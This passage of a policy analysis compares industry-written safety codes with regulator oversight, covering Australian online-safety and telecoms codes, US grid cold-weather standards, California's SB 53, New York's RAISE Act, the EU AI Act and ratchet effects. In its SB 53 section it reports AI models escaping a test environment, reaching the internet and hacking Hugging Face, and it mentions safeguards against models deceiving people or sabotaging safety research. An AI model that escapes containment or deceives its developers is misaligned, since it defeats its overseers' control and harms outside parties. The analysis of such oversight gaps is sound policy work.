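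The Act does not define how much protection is "appropriate", so a Commissioner can demand more as a hazard grows without waiting for a new law. A lenient Commissioner could also accept very little.

### Five online codes accepted and two refused

By the end of March 2023, the associations had submitted eight codes on child sexual abuse material, pro-terror material and other seriously harmful content. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, decided to register five, for social media, internet providers, app stores, hosting services and equipment. She refused two, one for apps, websites and file storage and the other for dating sites, online games and messaging. She postponed her decision on the eighth, for search engines.

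She objected that the refused storage code did not require services such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive to detect and flag known child sexual abuse material, and that the refused messaging code did not require this of email services and some partially encrypted messaging services. eSafety acknowledged that the associations had made significant amendments after its feedback in February, but Inman Grant called these basic requirements "non-negotiable". She also noted that reports of such material to her office had risen by 285% in a year, although some of that increase may reflect a greater willingness to report.

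Companies might resist these duties because of the cost, but also because scanning people's files and messages raises serious privacy questions. Under pure self-regulation, the companies would have settled those questions themselves, whereas under this system the Commissioner could overrule them and Parliament could overrule her.

Refusing a code also delayed binding rules. The five accepted codes took effect in December 2023, six months after registration, while the standards that replaced the two refused codes took effect a year later. The services with the weakest drafts therefore went longest without binding duties. An association might gain from submitting a weak draft if it expects the eventual standard to be no stricter than the code the regulator would have accepted.

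### How generative AI overtook the search engine code

The search engine code became outdated before it began. While eSafety was considering it, Microsoft and Google announced that they would build generative AI, which produces new text and images, into their search engines. The draft did not deal with this change. The dates come from eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
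| 11 April 2022 | eSafety asks two trade associations for a code |
| 18 November 2022 | The associations submit a draft |
| February 2023 | eSafety gives them its preliminary views |
| 31 March 2023 | The associations submit a new draft for registration |
| 31 May 2023 | eSafety reserves its decision because of generative AI and invites a revised code |
| 6 July 2023 | The associations submit a revised code |
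| 14 August 2023 | They submit another version after more feedback |
| 8 September 2023 | eSafety decides to register the code |

According to eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, the redraft extended the code to require search companies to reduce the risk of returning child abuse material in their results, including AI-generated results. They also had to take steps to prevent people from using AI features in search engines to create synthetic versions of such material.

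The registered text defines search functions and search results broadly enough to include AI features. Companies must take appropriate steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-written answers and summaries, and to reduce the safety risks of synthetic material accessible through search. Where relevant, they must also make it clear to users when they are dealing with AI.

eSafety decided to register the redrafted code 100 days after it decided to wait, which is quick compared with the other cases in this section. It helped that eSafety raised a single well-defined problem and asked for a new draft within four weeks, although the associations took five. It also helped that two companies had announced their plans publicly, because eSafety would have had no such warning if a company had quietly added a risky feature.

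eSafety could withhold its approval because the announcements came while the code was still awaiting a decision. If they had come a few months after registration, a code that ignored generative AI would already have been in force. The registered code reduces this risk by setting a review trigger for each company, which must review the danger before adding a feature that significantly increases it and must tell eSafety about significant changes.

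Many of the duties require only "appropriate" or "reasonable" steps. That wording can cover new technology without another redraft, but it lets the company decide first what is reasonable. Whether the code makes companies do more than they had planned will depend on how hard eSafety presses them to justify those decisions.

### Three years of revising the telecoms code

The Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code covers advertising, sales, contracts, billing and debt for Australian households and small businesses. The telecoms association began revising the 2019 version in May 2023, according to iTnews' *ACMA to set safeguards for telco consumers directly*. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) applies a test much like eSafety's when it decides whether to register the revised code.

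Fifteen months into the revision, ACMA (2024) sent the association a list of unresolved concerns. One was responsible selling, including sales staff's incentives. A salesperson who earns commission on every phone has a reason to sell customers more than they can afford, even if the code tells staff to treat people fairly. ACMA also objected that the drafters had removed the outcomes and expectations from each chapter. Without a stated outcome, a company can follow every listed step and still leave a customer with an unsuitable contract. Other concerns included when the new duties would start, who would count as a consumer and how the code would measure companies' performance.

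The association submitted its draft on 19 May 2025, and ACMA refused to register it that October. ACMA named four areas where the protections fell short:

- responsible selling
- credit assessments, which check whether a customer can afford a contract
- disconnection
- information about mobile coverage

ACMA considered the draft "a marked improvement on the existing Code" but still refused it. It asked whether the protections were adequate for people who now depend on their phones in almost every part of life. A regulator that only asked whether each edition was better than the last could keep approving small improvements while the hazard grew faster than the protections.

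ACMA gave the association 30 days, the shortest period the law allows, to fix the deficiencies in the 2019 code. The association produced another draft. Consumer groups agreed that it was better but urged ACMA to reject it, according to *Last-gasp industry changes aren't enough* (2025) by ACCAN, the main organisation representing Australian telecoms consumers.

In March 2026, ACMA announced that it would write an enforceable standard because it still did not have a code it could register. It also cited network outages, failures of the emergency number, problems with the 3G shutdown and poor selling practices. A standard would give it stronger powers that it could use more quickly. ACMA was still developing the standard in July 2026, according to its *Consumer Consultative Forum* (2026). The 2019 code remains in force until the standard begins.

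### Who was right about the telecoms code

The industry could fairly say that it had worked hard and improved the draft. ACMA praised its "extensive and constructive work" when taking over the job. The Internet Association of Australia, which represents smaller internet providers, fears that the replacement standard will not take enough account of how companies operate, and wants it to be "measured, practical and fit for purpose". A small provider may have nobody whose main job is compliance, and officials may not realise how much work a new duty creates.

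That is a good argument for consulting small providers and giving them time to adapt, but a weaker one for letting industry keep drafting the rules, because a regulator can make allowances in its own. Under ACMA's standard on domestic, family and sexual violence, most of the remaining duties for smaller providers began only in April 2026.

Consumer groups thought ACMA had been far too patient. Fair Call Coalition's *Self-regulation for telcos clearly not working* (2025) cites documents that ACCAN obtained under freedom of information law. By the coalition's account, ACMA had resolved in May 2023 to regulate sales, credit checks, financial hardship and domestic violence directly unless the revision made significant progress by the end of the year. Standards on hardship and domestic violence followed after the minister intervened, but the industry still wrote the rules on sales and credit checks.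 The documents were heavily redacted and the coalition was campaigning for direct regulation, so its reading may be one-sided. But ACMA was still worried about selling practices well after the deadline, according to its own letter.

Twenty-two consumer groups had left the review by then. Their departure probably made the draft less credible, but it also removed the people most likely to notice a missing protection.

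The coalition described harm that continued during the delay. Mob Strong Debt Help, a debt service for First Nations people, said calls about telecoms companies had tripled in a year. A survey found that 55% of Australians had experienced a problem with a telecoms service in 2024, and nearly half of those people did not complain. These figures do not measure the harm caused by the delay, because a "problem" might be a slow connection and nobody knows how many of the calls a better code would have prevented. The penalties the coalition cites for unconscionable sales, A$50 million for Telstra and A$100 million for Optus, are more telling because they concern the kind of selling that ACMA wanted the code to address.

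Those penalties came under general consumer law, which protected customers to some extent while the code remained unchanged. The separate standards on hardship and domestic violence also helped protect them. When a regulator moves the most urgent duties out of a disputed code, vulnerable customers do not have to wait for agreement on everything else. ACMA could have moved the duties on sales and credit checks into separate standards in 2024 too.

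Delay can also save the companies money. Suppose proper credit checks would cost them A$2 million a month in lost sales. Postponing the checks from the end of 2023 to July 2026 would save them A$62 million, even if nobody in the industry had tried to cause the delay. The regulator's power to refuse a new code does little to change this while the old code stays in force. A firm deadline would help, if the regulator's own standard applied from that date unless the industry had produced an acceptable code.

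### US power plants and the cold

Under US law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether reliability standards for the electricity grid become binding, but it cannot write them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-based body, develops the standards. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a subject. Either body can enforce an approved standard, with FERC overseeing NERC.

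In February 2011, freezing weather disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest and forced grid operators to cut off customers in rotation, which made cold protection an obvious subject for a standard. Investigators recommended better winter protection, and NERC responded with guidance that plant owners were free to ignore. A 2019 federal report on a later cold spell called for binding rules, but none was in force when a worse storm struck in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people in Texas and the South Central United States lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). It was the largest deliberate power cut that US grid operators had ever made to keep a grid stable.

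The voluntary guidance had the same problem as Responsible Care, since most of the harm from a blackout fell on people other than the plant's owner. Electricity prices soar during a shortage, so an owner does have some incentive to keep the plant running. But owners can easily put off spending money to prepare for a storm that may not come for ten years, and the guidance carried no penalty for delay.

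FERC approved the first binding cold-weather rules in August 2021, ten and a half years after the 2011 failures. They dealt with emergency planning and the exchange of data. NERC then wrote a separate standard on preparing plants for extreme cold, and FERC has now approved three versions of it:

| FERC's approval | What FERC ordered at the same time |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Changes to the standard, and a plan to collect data on how it was working |
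| June 2024 | Clearer exemptions, checks on every exemption, shorter deadlines for repairs, approval of any extension and more frequent reviews, all within nine months |
| September 2025 | Reports every two years on exemptions and on how owners define extreme cold |

The exemptions mattered because they let an owner refuse to fix a known weakness. Earlier versions referred to "reasonable cost" and "good business practices", which made it hard to say when an owner was wrong to refuse. The version approved in 2025 removed those phrases and listed the circumstances that qualify for an exemption. An enforcement body, usually a regional one, must confirm that each exemption is valid, and the owner must review it at least every three years.

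The standard still lets an owner seek an exemption if the work would be so expensive that a plant would close early or a new one would never open. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wanted FERC to remove these grounds, arguing that officials could not judge them objectively and that owners had had enough warning to prepare. A council of grid operators also called them subjective. There is a reasonable case for the exemptions, since a plant that fails in the worst cold may still supply power on milder winter days. But the owner knows far more than the enforcement body about whether the plant would close.

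FERC approved the standard with these exemptions and ordered NERC to collect data on their use. It could not have deleted the exemptions itself, and sending the standard back would have left the looser 2024 version in force for another winter. FERC did change the starting date to 1 October 2025. NERC's formula would probably have delayed the rules until January, halfway through the winter.

FERC approved a flawed standard and ordered improvements at the same time, which avoided the long wait that followed ACMA's refusal. Plant owners had to meet each version while NERC worked on the next. But weak wording can survive several rounds, and some of the new deadlines are long. An owner has up to 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new measures, so a plant could go through four winters before the work is finished. The data FERC has ordered should help show whether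 owners are misusing the exemptions. The test of the standard itself will be how many plants fail in the next severe freeze, compared with similar plants in similar cold before the rules.

### Surveillance and threats

A regulator that gets a good code still has to get companies to follow it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep promises to police themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, and looked for improvements in compliance practices and results.

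Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel argue that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A manager who adopts a programme to placate an inspector, rather than because it seems right, may lose interest once the inspector has gone.

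Part of this pattern could arise because regulators are likely to threaten companies they already distrust. Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. All these facilities were subject to a law with penalties, whether or not a regulator had threatened them directly, so the pattern does not show that sanctions are useless. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's magazine account of the research, another scholar says there is plenty of evidence that "big sticks lead to better compliance".

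Extra inspections in Gujarat had disappointing results, but they seldom led to a severe penalty, so they don't necessarily show that surveillance is unimportant. Surveillance may work best when companies believe that a regulator will act on what it sees, even if the regulator rarely has to say that it will.

The Australian regulators threatened to reject or replace trade associations' drafts, and the drafts improved. Short and Toffel studied what companies did after making a promise, so their results do not count against using a threat to get a stricter code. They do suggest that the threat will not be enough to make companies follow it. Under its new standard, ACMA will be able to penalize companies faster, but it will also need to check how they sell phones and assess credit, starting with those that have the worst records.

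## Laws that hold AI companies to the frameworks they write

Australia's online safety regulator can refuse an industry code that doesn't protect people enough. California's law on advanced AI gives no one that power over a company's safety framework, but it requires the company to follow the framework it wrote. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. The EU also has a code of practice that independent experts drafted.

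### How a promise becomes enforceable

A law of this kind lets an AI company write its own framework, then requires the company to publish it, comply with it and explain significant changes. Anthropic proposed a similar approach in 2025 that would also have companies certify their compliance.

These laws help by making it illegal for a company to break the promises in its framework. Anthropic faced no legal penalty for finishing its 2024 tests three days late. If a company now missed the same deadline in a framework that California's law covers, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

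The side effect is that a company reduces its legal risk by promising less or by writing vaguely. An invented clause about outside testing shows the difference:

- **Precise:** "Before we release a model that reaches Tier 2 for cyberattacks, two outside evaluators will each have 20 working days to test it. We will publish their conclusions on the day of release."
- **Vague:** "We may seek input from outside experts, where appropriate, before we release our most capable models."

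A company that gives an evaluator only 12 days has clearly broken the precise clause, but it could consult nobody without breaking the vague one. Real frameworks contain similarly vague wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, states: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

Legal penalties give a company a reason to leave details such as test methods out of its framework, and may make it less willing to volunteer that it missed a deadline. Vague wording can also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic removed fixed test methods from its policy in 2024, before any of these laws applied, because it thought they went out of date.

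The fine itself is small. California's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A company that would lose far more than the fine by delaying a release has little financial reason to keep its promise, unless a court case would also drive away customers or investors.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models must publish a framework if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

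The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

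SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for any of these topics. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years and still have described its approach to thresholds. The Attorney General can sue over a document that does not comply with the law. That probably includes a framework that leaves out a topic, but it is much less clear that it includes one that covers a topic weakly or vaguely.

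The law also lets companies weaken their frameworks. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, but nobody has to accept the justification. Suppose a company deletes its promise of outside testing on 1 March and releases a model on 5 March. The public might not learn about the deletion until the end of the month.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

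SB 53's definition of an incident proved too narrow in its first year. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). It counts losing control of a model as an incident only if this causes death, bodily injury, or harm on the catastrophic scale above. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit deception.

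Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Companies rarely seek stricter rules after their own accidents, but the request does not show how strict a law OpenAI would accept.

Checking whether companies comply is also a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to do this, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but the law's text supports its point. A company must describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outsiders were involved, but it does not have to pass an audit.

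Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules could entrench policies that do not work, but that waiting could leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but vague frameworks would also produce less evidence. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail frameworks should have as one of the choices California still has to make.

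### The first alleged breaches

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing the model.

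OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked this ability.

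If OpenAI could settle an ambiguity in its own favour when it released the model, the earlier promise would protect people very little. A clarification before release would have given outsiders a chance to object. SB 53 excuses a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception could cover OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but not a breach of the framework itself.

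In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that OpenAI's new governance framework has risk tiers from one to three. OpenAI had not published a tier in any risk category for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and it had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework.

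OpenAI could argue that tiers were unsuitable in a particular case, because it promises to use them to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results, by the time it releases a model. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness assessments covered much the same ground. Its position seems weakest on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk.

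The Attorney General's office said in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so the Midas Project cannot ask a court to decide whether its reading is right. The law also does not specify how to count violations. Three releases with no published tier in four categories could count as three violations or twelve, with a maximum penalty of $3 million or $12 million.

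### Whether the frameworks became vaguer

At least two companies now have documents for their legal duties that are separate from their main safety frameworks. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and uses its governance framework for specific legal obligations. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its statutory duties.

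Separating a company's safety policy from its legal framework could encourage companies to keep ambitious policies, because they could experiment in the policy without creating a legal duty. It could also mean that the law doesn't cover their most important promises. A court might not accept the separation, since SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could fit that definition too. Whichever document a company calls its legal framework, the law prohibits the company from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

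OpenAI's governance framework is more exact than its Preparedness Framework in some places. It adds tiers for loss of control and keeps a fairly specific threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI also promises in it not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

But it does not define "acceptable" with a number, and it commits only to "appropriate" safeguards without listing them for each tier. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. By comparison, a METR (2025) template based on the EU code has the company describe the safeguards required at each tier and estimate when its models may reach higher tiers.

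None of this proves that the laws made frameworks vaguer. The ambiguous wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute came from a framework that OpenAI had not written mainly as a legal document, and parts of the newer one are admittedly experimental. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it did not cite legal penalties as a reason. A researcher could test this by using Zhu's method to trace commitments across framework versions from before and after January 2026, and by comparing large companies with those below California's revenue threshold.

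### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a much stronger bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original bill prohibited large developers from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could therefore have followed its own framework and still broken the law. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

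Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her concern was reasonable, since companies and courts could have disagreed about what made a risk unreasonable. But the amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the prohibition instead of clarifying it. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

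New York's amended law covers the same companies as California's and lists the same ten topics. However, it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one (New York State Senate, 2026). This gives the state a better argument against a framework that only promises appropriate measures, although a detailed description of a weak safeguard would still comply.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It can't approve or refuse a framework, but it can write regulations and may require companies to send it their frameworks. It could probably use these powers to specify what "in detail" means, which would make frameworks less vague without the state having to choose every threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

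Large developers must also file a statement with the office and pay a share of its costs before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its major owners and its contacts. It does not have to show that a model is safe, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's law covers more models than California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to the public or the economy, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this is a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's AI Office can also designate models below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* (2026).

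Developers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. They can use the code of practice to show that they comply. A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

Companies still write their own frameworks, but outsiders wrote the code's requirements for what those frameworks contain. The Commission can also judge whether a company has met the AI Act itself. It can request information, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Vague wording is less useful to companies because the Commission can ask them what it means.

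The EU's maximum fine is also much larger, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to impose these fines from August 2026.

EU rules also affect what a company must do when circumstances change. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and to draw up a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it is not following the code. But the company still makes the first judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the Commission needs enough expertise to challenge that judgement.

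| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that need a framework | Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | Same as California | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations or designated by the AI Office |
| Required content | How the company approaches ten topics | In detail, how it handles the same ten topics | Risk assessment, safeguards and security that meet the code |
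| Power over weak content | No power to refuse; can sue over a non-compliant document | No power to refuse; can write regulations | Commission can find that the company has not met the Act |
| After a material change | Publish the text and a justification within 30 days | Same as California | Give the AI Office the updated framework |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Without undue delay |
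| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### Federal override and three proposals in Congress

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Trump administration would prefer one federal law to several state ones. Alston & Bird describe a December 2025 executive order intended to challenge state AI laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress or a court would have to override these laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

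Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they would let outsiders question a company's own standards:

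- **The FRONTIER Act.** A July draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), provides for licensed outside bodies to assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. This would address the quality of the text as well as compliance with it. The later version sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on what assessors considered adequate.
- **The MONITOR Act.** A company would need approval before it released an advanced model. The regulator could refuse a model even if the company had followed its own framework. A company that had to persuade a regulator would also have a reason to describe its tests and safeguards precisely.
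- **The SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, which would give them a better view of what a framework left out. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, whatever pace the company's own framework allowed. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

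## Ratchets that raise standards and ratchets that lower them

A ratchet is a rule or pressure that makes a standard either stricter or weaker and makes the change hard to reverse. SB 53 gives an AI company a reason to promise less, because the state can penalise it for breaking a promise. Even a ratchet that makes codes stricter may give companies a reason to hide what they can achieve, if regulators turn their best performance into the next requirement.

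### The ratchet effect

Economists studied this problem in centrally planned economies, where planners often raised a factory's target after the factory beat it. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". Managers had to weigh this year's reward against a harder target later. The ratchet effect occurs when the harder target matters more and the firm holds back.

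A safety code can create the same incentive. Suppose a firm develops a better safeguard. Showing it would gain the firm 3 now because customers would feel safer, but the regulator would then make that level of safety compulsory. The firm would lose 5 because it could no longer relax the safeguard when it is inconvenient. If the firm values each year at 0.8 of the year before, a loss of 5 in *t* years counts as 5 × 0.8^t today.

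| When the rule tightens | Cost in today's terms | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 4.00 | Hides the safeguard |
| After two years | 3.20 | Hides the safeguard |
| After three years | 2.56 | Shows the safeguard |

This conflicts with the need to revise codes quickly. A regulator that tightens the rule after a year may never learn that a better safeguard exists. One that waits three years will learn about it, but other firms can operate without it until then.

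The regulator also has to convince the firm that it will wait before requiring a safeguard that works. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who does not know how productive a firm is. The planner offers a reward scheme, observes the firm's output and then revises the scheme. A productive firm may imitate an unproductive one to keep the easier terms. The planner would do better by committing in advance to how it will revise the scheme, but firms may not believe such a promise. The planner could change its mind, a successor might not feel bound, or new information might make the promise look unwise. For example, once a regulator knows that a safeguard works, waiting three years to require it may seem reckless.

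A planner who cannot make a believable promise may instead offer a larger reward at the start. In the example, raising the firm's gain from 3 to more than 4 would persuade it to show the safeguard even if the rule tightened after one year.

Another partial remedy is to base each firm's requirement on what its rivals achieve. A firm's own safeguard then does not directly raise its requirement, so the firm can gain 3 without the later cost of 5. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost works this way, and Williams and Freund think it supports a "race to the top". But if rivals copy the firm's safeguard, the firm's requirement will eventually rise. A small group of companies could also agree to hold back on safeguards. And rivals' performance shows only what is achievable, which may be far from safe.

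It is hard to know how strong the ratchet effect is in practice. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an employment experiment in which substantial ratchet effects almost disappeared when the researchers introduced competition in the labour market. But a factory cannot easily switch regulators the way a worker can look for another employer. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) warns that tests in earlier research could detect the effect among managers when it was not there.

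Technology-based limits can discourage sewage works from improving treatment because good performance can lead to stricter limits, according to the Water Research Foundation's *Regulatory Permitting and Optimization Strategies* (2022). It recommends "safe harbor" programmes, which let a plant try new methods with less regulatory risk. It also suggests letting plants temporarily use spare capacity for extra treatment without triggering a lower limit.

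The EPA (2024) reported that neither regulators nor the organisations they regulate thought weaker standards would speed up innovation. Utility managers said permit requirements could push them to try new methods.

### Dangerous capabilities that companies do not declare

An AI company may have a reason to hide a danger as well as a safeguard. If declaring that a model has reached a capability threshold triggers costly duties, the company gains by not declaring it or by testing less thoroughly. Suppose a thorough test has a 40% chance of finding a capability that would cost the company 50 to guard against. The test's expected cost is 20, plus the cost of running it. A weaker test with a 10% chance has an expected cost of 5, and the company can still report the result truthfully.

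Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it this kind of incentive. The argument makes sense, but it needs support from other sources because Anthropic used it to justify a less demanding policy.

The best evidence comes from another industry. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported far more plants just below a pollution limit than independent checks found in that range. This shows that firms and their auditors can distort measurements near a threshold when exceeding it is expensive, but it doesn't prove that AI companies do the same.

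Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met only after it had dropped its pause commitment. This fits the argument too, though its duties to investors may also explain the timing. OpenAI's behaviour partly contradicts it, since the company rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity even though that rating requires safeguards. OpenAI then interpreted the requirement narrowly, which suggests that a company can also reduce the burden of a declaration by disputing what it requires.

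None of these cases shows that an AI company knowingly concealed a dangerous capability. A better test would be for outsiders to repeat a random sample of companies' evaluations. If the companies' results clustered just below the thresholds and the outsiders' results did not, that would be strong evidence that the incentive was influencing the companies' results.

The risk is greater when a company has more freedom to choose its tests. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That may be an honest description of the science, but it leaves more decisions to people who would prefer not to find that a model has passed one.

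A code could reduce this incentive by requiring the stronger safeguards unless the company shows that a model does not need them. The company would then benefit from a thorough test that found no danger. An outsider would still have to judge the evidence, because the company would want to prove the model was safe.

### Rules against weakening water permits

Under the US Clean Water Act, factories and sewage works need permits that limit what they discharge. When a permit is renewed, the new limits generally cannot be looser than the old ones. The EPA introduced rules against weakening permits in 1979, and Congress added its own version in 1987. Elder's *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules* explained Congress's version to EPA and state officials.

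The EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) lists exceptions that let the regulator relax some limits if the plant has changed substantially, the original permit contained a technical mistake, or an event beyond the plant's control gives it good cause. A plant that installed and properly ran the required equipment but still could not comply may also get a looser limit, but no looser than the level it achieved. Even when an exception applies, the new limit must not cause a breach of water quality standards or national treatment rules.

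One of the manual's examples shows how this floor works. A plant is allowed to discharge up to 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre, but it discharges 100 and asks for a limit of 100. The river does not meet its quality standard, but new modelling shows that it would if the plant's limit were 75. The regulator can therefore relax the limit to 75, but not to 100 just to match the plant's existing practice.

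The protection has a large gap because the Act does not stop the EPA from weakening the national treatment rules that many permits depend on (Johnston 2019, *Resisting Deregulation*). States can then relax those permits, as long as the discharges do not cause or contribute to a breach of water quality standards. The Act also has exceptions. In *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, a landowner challenged the limits in a 2017 permit, and an appeals court ruled that the EPA had properly applied an exception.

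Water pollution has fallen since the Act. The University of California's agriculture and natural resources division (UC ANR) reports that the share of rivers safe for fishing rose by 12 percent between 1972 and 2001. It quotes one of the researchers as saying that the Act contributed substantially to the decline, although almost all of 20 economic analyses found that its costs exceeded its measured benefits. These findings concern the whole Act, so they do not show how much the rule against weakening permits achieved.

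The rule may also create a ratchet effect. NACWA (2017), the association of public wastewater utilities, told the EPA that the rule discourages voluntary or early improvements. NACWA wanted a looser rule, but its concern is plausible because a utility that accepts a stricter limit may not be able to go back if the limit proves too costly. The legal article *Antibacksliding* warns permit holders to examine limits carefully before agreeing to them. A firm that follows this advice may bargain harder for a loose initial limit.

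An AI code could adopt the same floor. A company could then replace a promise that proved unworkable, such as Anthropic's sixfold testing margin, only if the replacement kept risk within a stated limit. Most AI companies would first have to state such a limit, which they do poorly in their frameworks.

### Scheduled tightening under the Montreal Protocol

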